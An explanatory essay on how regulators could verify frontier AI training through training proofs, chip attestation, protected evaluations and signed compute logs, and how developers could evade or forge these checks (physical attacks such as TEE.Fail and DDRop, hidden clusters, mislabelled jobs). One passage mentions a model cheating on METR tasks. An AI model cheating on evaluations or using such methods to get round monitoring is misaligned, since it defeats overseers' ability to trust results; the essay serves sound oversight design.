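Suppose a developer could easily prove every step of a frontier training run. The regulator would know that a particular dataset and procedure had turned particular starting weights into the final model. It could work out how much compute the run needed and confirm that entry in the developer's compute ledger. It would also know that the developer hadn't trained the model on anything else up to that checkpoint. Any later fine-tuning would need a new proof.

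The regulator still wouldn't know what the model could do, which even the developer learns only by testing it. The regulator also wouldn't know where the training data came from, because the proof would be just as valid if an undeclared model had written half of the text.

A perfect proof for one model also wouldn't support a completeness claim, because the developer could have trained another model without recording it. Nguyen and colleagues deliberately let researchers experiment without keeping records and submit only the runs they want verified. This suits scientists, who rarely know the right settings until they have tried several. But a regulator that adopted the same rule would have no record of a strong model from one of those experiments.

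## Hardware attestation of what ran on the chips

A developer would find it much harder to hide a training run if its chips kept a signed log of everything they did. AI chips don't yet keep such logs, but many already support remote attestation, in which a chip sends a signed message identifying the software it is running.

### How a chip signs a report

Nvidia explains how its H100 chip does this:

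1. Nvidia burns a secret key into each chip. The chip can sign messages with the key, but its owner can't read it. Nvidia keeps a matching public key, which can confirm a signature but can't produce one.
2. When the chip starts up, it hashes its built-in software. These hashes are called measurements.
3. A verifier asks for a report and sends a new random number. The chip signs a report containing the measurements and that number, which stops the owner from reusing an old report.
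4. The verifier checks that the signature belongs to a genuine chip, that Nvidia hasn't withdrawn the chip's certificate, and that the measurements match the values Nvidia expects.

Such a report would show a regulator that a genuine H100 is running genuine Nvidia software, but not which model it is running. According to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, the results include the versions of the chip's driver and firmware and whether the measurements match. To identify the model, a program on the server's main processor has to hash the weights and include the hash in that processor's own signed report. Intel recommends attesting the main processor and the AI chips together, although its service still sends the AI chips' part to Nvidia for checking.

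The main processor can also shield a program from the server's owner by running it in a trusted execution environment, which has encrypted memory that even the machine's administrator shouldn't be able to read or change. An H100 in protected mode joins this environment and exchanges only encrypted data with the processor.

### What today's chips support

Nvidia says its last three generations of data-centre chips, Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin, have a protected mode. In its newest racks, this mode covers 72 AI chips and the links between them as one unit. Google has supported attested workloads on its TPU chips since the sixth generation. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes network cards and switches that can attest their own firmware.

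Nvidia claims that protected work runs at up to 98% of normal speed. On the H100, calculations lose no speed, but encryption limits traffic between the main processor and the chip to about 4 gigabytes a second. At that rate, filling the chip's 80-gigabyte memory would take about 20 seconds. This delay hardly matters for a model that stays in memory for hours, but the limit could slow down work that constantly moves data in and out.

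None of these products gives a regulator a signed record of the jobs a chip has run. The closest is probably Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service from Nvidia. It collects figures on power, temperature and use from each server, and checks every day that each chip's firmware and configuration are genuine. Nvidia's description doesn't mention such a record. The owner of an H100 server can also switch protected mode off, run something else and switch it back on. Protected mode also disables the H100's performance counters, because an attacker could use them to infer secrets, but an inspector might want them to check utilisation for a compute reconciliation.

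| Function | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Show that a chip is genuine and its firmware unaltered | Existing chips |
| Run a model where the server's owner can't see or change it | Existing chips |
| Add the model's fingerprint to a signed report | Existing chips, with software that both sides have agreed on |
| Record every job a chip runs | New firmware, or monitoring devices outside the chip |
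| Stop the owner from switching the record off | New firmware or hardware |

### Testing a model without seeing it

If a regulator tests an unreleased model on the developer's servers, the developer could copy the questions. If the test runs on the regulator's servers, someone there could steal the weights. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues describe a prototype that avoids both problems by running the test in a protected environment:

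1. The environment starts from published software and creates a new encryption key. It signs a report that contains the software's measurement and the public half of the key.
2. The developer and the auditor each check the report. The developer then encrypts its weights so that only the environment can read them, and the auditor does the same with the test code and questions.
3. The environment hashes what it has received, runs the test and produces a single overall score.
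4. It signs a second report, which ties the score to the fingerprints of the model, code and questions, and publishes the report in a public log.

The regulator learns the score and the model's fingerprint, and the developer never sees the questions. The output is too short for a dishonest auditor to smuggle out the weights in it, since a score out of 500 can carry at most nine bits of information.

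The design also lets people confirm that they are using the model that was tested, since the environment can sign each answer together with the model's fingerprint. A regulator could ask a developer to use this feature internally. If the developer had submitted a weaker checkpoint than the one its staff used, the fingerprints wouldn't match. This check would work only if the staff had no other way to run models.

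Schnabl and colleagues tested a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. The protected environment cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, a little over twice as much as ordinary processors without protection. A GPU without protection did the same work for $0.12, so the protected test cost about 48 times as much. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches its test on ordinary processors without protection.)

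The prototype was also very slow, at 1.84 tokens a second. At that speed, the 100 million tokens that AISI allowed Claude Mythos Preview for each simulated attack would take about 1.7 years. The researchers also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full version on the GPU. They attributed the gap to the compression and a smaller context size. A regulator checking whether a capability falls below a threshold would want to avoid such a loss of performance.

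Better hardware should fix most of this. Schnabl and colleagues expected protected GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as five times, but wrote that protected mode couldn't yet work across several GPUs. Nvidia's 72-chip racks appear to have removed that limit. If independent tests confirm anything close to Nvidia's 98% figure, overhead will no longer be a serious objection to protected testing.

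An auditor who receives only a score still can't tell whether the model cheated. METR could tell that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated because it saw what the model did during the tasks. Software inside the environment could search the transcripts for cheating, but it would miss kinds that nobody had anticipated. Releasing some transcripts would help, but the developer would probably insist on seeing them first, and the transcripts would reveal the questions.

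### Signed logs and completeness claims

A protected test gives a regulator evidence about one model. To look for undeclared models, the regulator would need a log from every chip. For each job, the chip would sign an entry with the start and end times, the number of operations, the program's hash, and the fingerprints of the weights it loaded and saved. Each entry would also contain the previous entry's hash, so nobody could delete an entry unnoticed.

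Signed entries would be harder to forge than the job logs in an ordinary compute reconciliation, and they would link each job to particular weights. If a job saved weights that were not on the developer's list, the inspector would know which file to ask about.

These logs are the technical route to a completeness claim because training a hidden model takes chip time. The inspector doesn't have to find the model if the declared jobs left too little time to train it. The 50,000-chip cluster in the compute reconciliation had 72 million chip-hours available over 60 days. Suppose signed logs accounted for 99% of them, and the developer said the chips were switched off or under repair for the rest. At 40% utilisation, the missing 720,000 chip-hours would be enough for:

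720,000 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Even at full speed, the chips would have reached only about a quarter of the threshold, so the developer couldn't have hidden a run above it in that time. The ordinary reconciliation left more than ten times as much computing unexplained.

But this result applies only to the chips that the regulator knows about. Suppose the developer had another 5,000 chips in a building it never declared. In the same 60 days, those chips could do about 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the EU threshold, and the logs from the other 50,000 would show no discrepancies.

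A regulator could start its list of chips with the manufacturer's records. Nvidia keeps the public key for each H100, so a regulator with all the keys could request a log from each chip and investigate any that never returned one. The keys wouldn't show where a chip went after someone resold or smuggled it. Nvidia says its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology. Its monitoring software can detect a chip's location, but according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*, owners don't have to install it, which may limit its value against smugglers. Analysts using satellite images would probably miss a building with only 5,000 chips.

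### What could be built, and how soon

The Oxford Martin study by Harack and colleagues examines how governments could check each other's compliance with AI treaties. It makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers can spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. Its verification system therefore has to cover small sites as well as large ones, and to work for military users who won't reveal what they are doing.

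Harack and colleagues propose two ways to record what ran on the chips. One uses the protected mode of existing chips to produce cryptographic commitments to the code and data in each job. The other uses devices in the network equipment to produce commitments to all the traffic passing through. With either method, the chips' owner later sends the original data to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together. Software there checks whether the data match the commitments and whether the work followed the rules, and only the result leaves the building.

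Harack and colleagues estimate that devices outside the chip might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and deploy, because they don't need the most advanced manufacturing. New functions inside AI chips would take several years to spread through the world's data centres, and might need the cooperation of chipmakers such as Nvidia and Huawei. Several months seems optimistic for the network devices, since the researchers also say that many questions remain about the difficulty, cost and time of installing them at scale. They rate the whole system as workable, assuming five years of serious effort.

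Simpler devices might be ready sooner. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests power meters and monitors for traffic between chips, which would detect tampering and sign their readings. Those readings could contradict a developer's claim that a cluster had been idle, but they couldn't show what a chip was computing.

Nobody knows what a full system would cost. The most optimistic estimate the board collected, tens of millions of dollars, is less than the price of one large training run. At $2 per chip-hour, the 60 days on 50,000 chips in the earlier example would cost $144 million. A 2% slowdown would add about $3 million. Inspecting the hardware and guarding a neutral data centre would be a continuing and probably larger expense.

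Security may be a bigger obstacle than money. Rivals could learn from a log when a company trains its models and how much compute it uses. A device with access to all of a cluster's traffic would also be an obvious target for spies. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that the protected mode in current chips probably can't withstand every attack by a state. Logs would reveal less if they contained only hashes, or if people outside the company had to wait a few months to read them.

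Buyers might also suspect that a monitoring feature does more than its maker admits. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. This is a good reason to prefer separate devices, which manufacturers could build with older technology that both sides can inspect.

Objections to surveillance are strong against compulsory logs in every chip, including the graphics cards in home computers, but much weaker against logs for clusters of several thousand AI chips, which few companies own. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that exempting consumer cards would leave a gap, because the best ones are nearly as powerful as AI chips. To exploit that gap, a developer would have to buy and connect thousands of consumer cards without anyone noticing.

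### How a false report could look genuine

In 2025, researchers published several attacks on protected environments. In these attacks, someone with physical access to a server attaches a small device to its memory. An attacker using one of them, TEE.Fail, could obtain attestation keys and use them to defeat the protection on Nvidia's GPUs, according to SC Media. Anyone with those keys can sign a false report that passes every check. Intel (2025) responded that it considers such physical attacks out of scope. A newer attack, DDRop, can also forge attestation, using a device that costs less than $200. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that no simple software patch can stop it.

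Intel's position is reasonable for customers who rent servers from a large cloud company and mainly worry about hackers. A regulator faces a different risk, because the developer it is checking may own the servers and have months of unsupervised access to them. The regulator should rely on signed reports only if someone also guards the chips, for example with seals, cameras and surprise inspections.

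A report can also come from the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes research in which an attacker redirected a user's connection from a genuine server to a compromised one. The user couldn't tell, because the protocol checks a server's software but not its location. A developer might similarly answer a regulator's requests from one set of chips while doing hidden work on another. Inspectors could make this harder by visiting the cluster and recording which key belongs to which chip.

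The regulator has to trust the chipmaker too. A manufacturer could issue a certificate for a fake chip, by mistake or because its government ordered it to. The problem would be worst at Google, which trains its models on chips it designs itself and would be vouching for its own work. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from several manufacturers, so that a forger would have to defeat all of them. But they acknowledge that a flaw in any one of these systems could expose the weights and the test questions.

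Even if the hardware is secure, the log can be misleading, because a measurement identifies a program without showing what it does. A developer could register a program as an evaluation tool when it also trained the model it was supposed to test, and every entry in the log would still be correct. To catch this, the regulator would have to read the source code, compile it and confirm that the result has the registered hash. That is manageable for one test program, but researchers at a large developer might change their training code hundreds of times a day. The regulator could more easily approve one small program that launches every job and records the weights before and after, whatever the job's own code does.

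That program still wouldn't detect a lie about a job's purpose. If a model wrote 10 trillion tokens, the log would show that it had produced text and that its weights hadn't changed. The entry would look the same whether the text went to customers or was used to train a hidden model on chips the regulator didn't know about. The inspector would have to find out where the text went.
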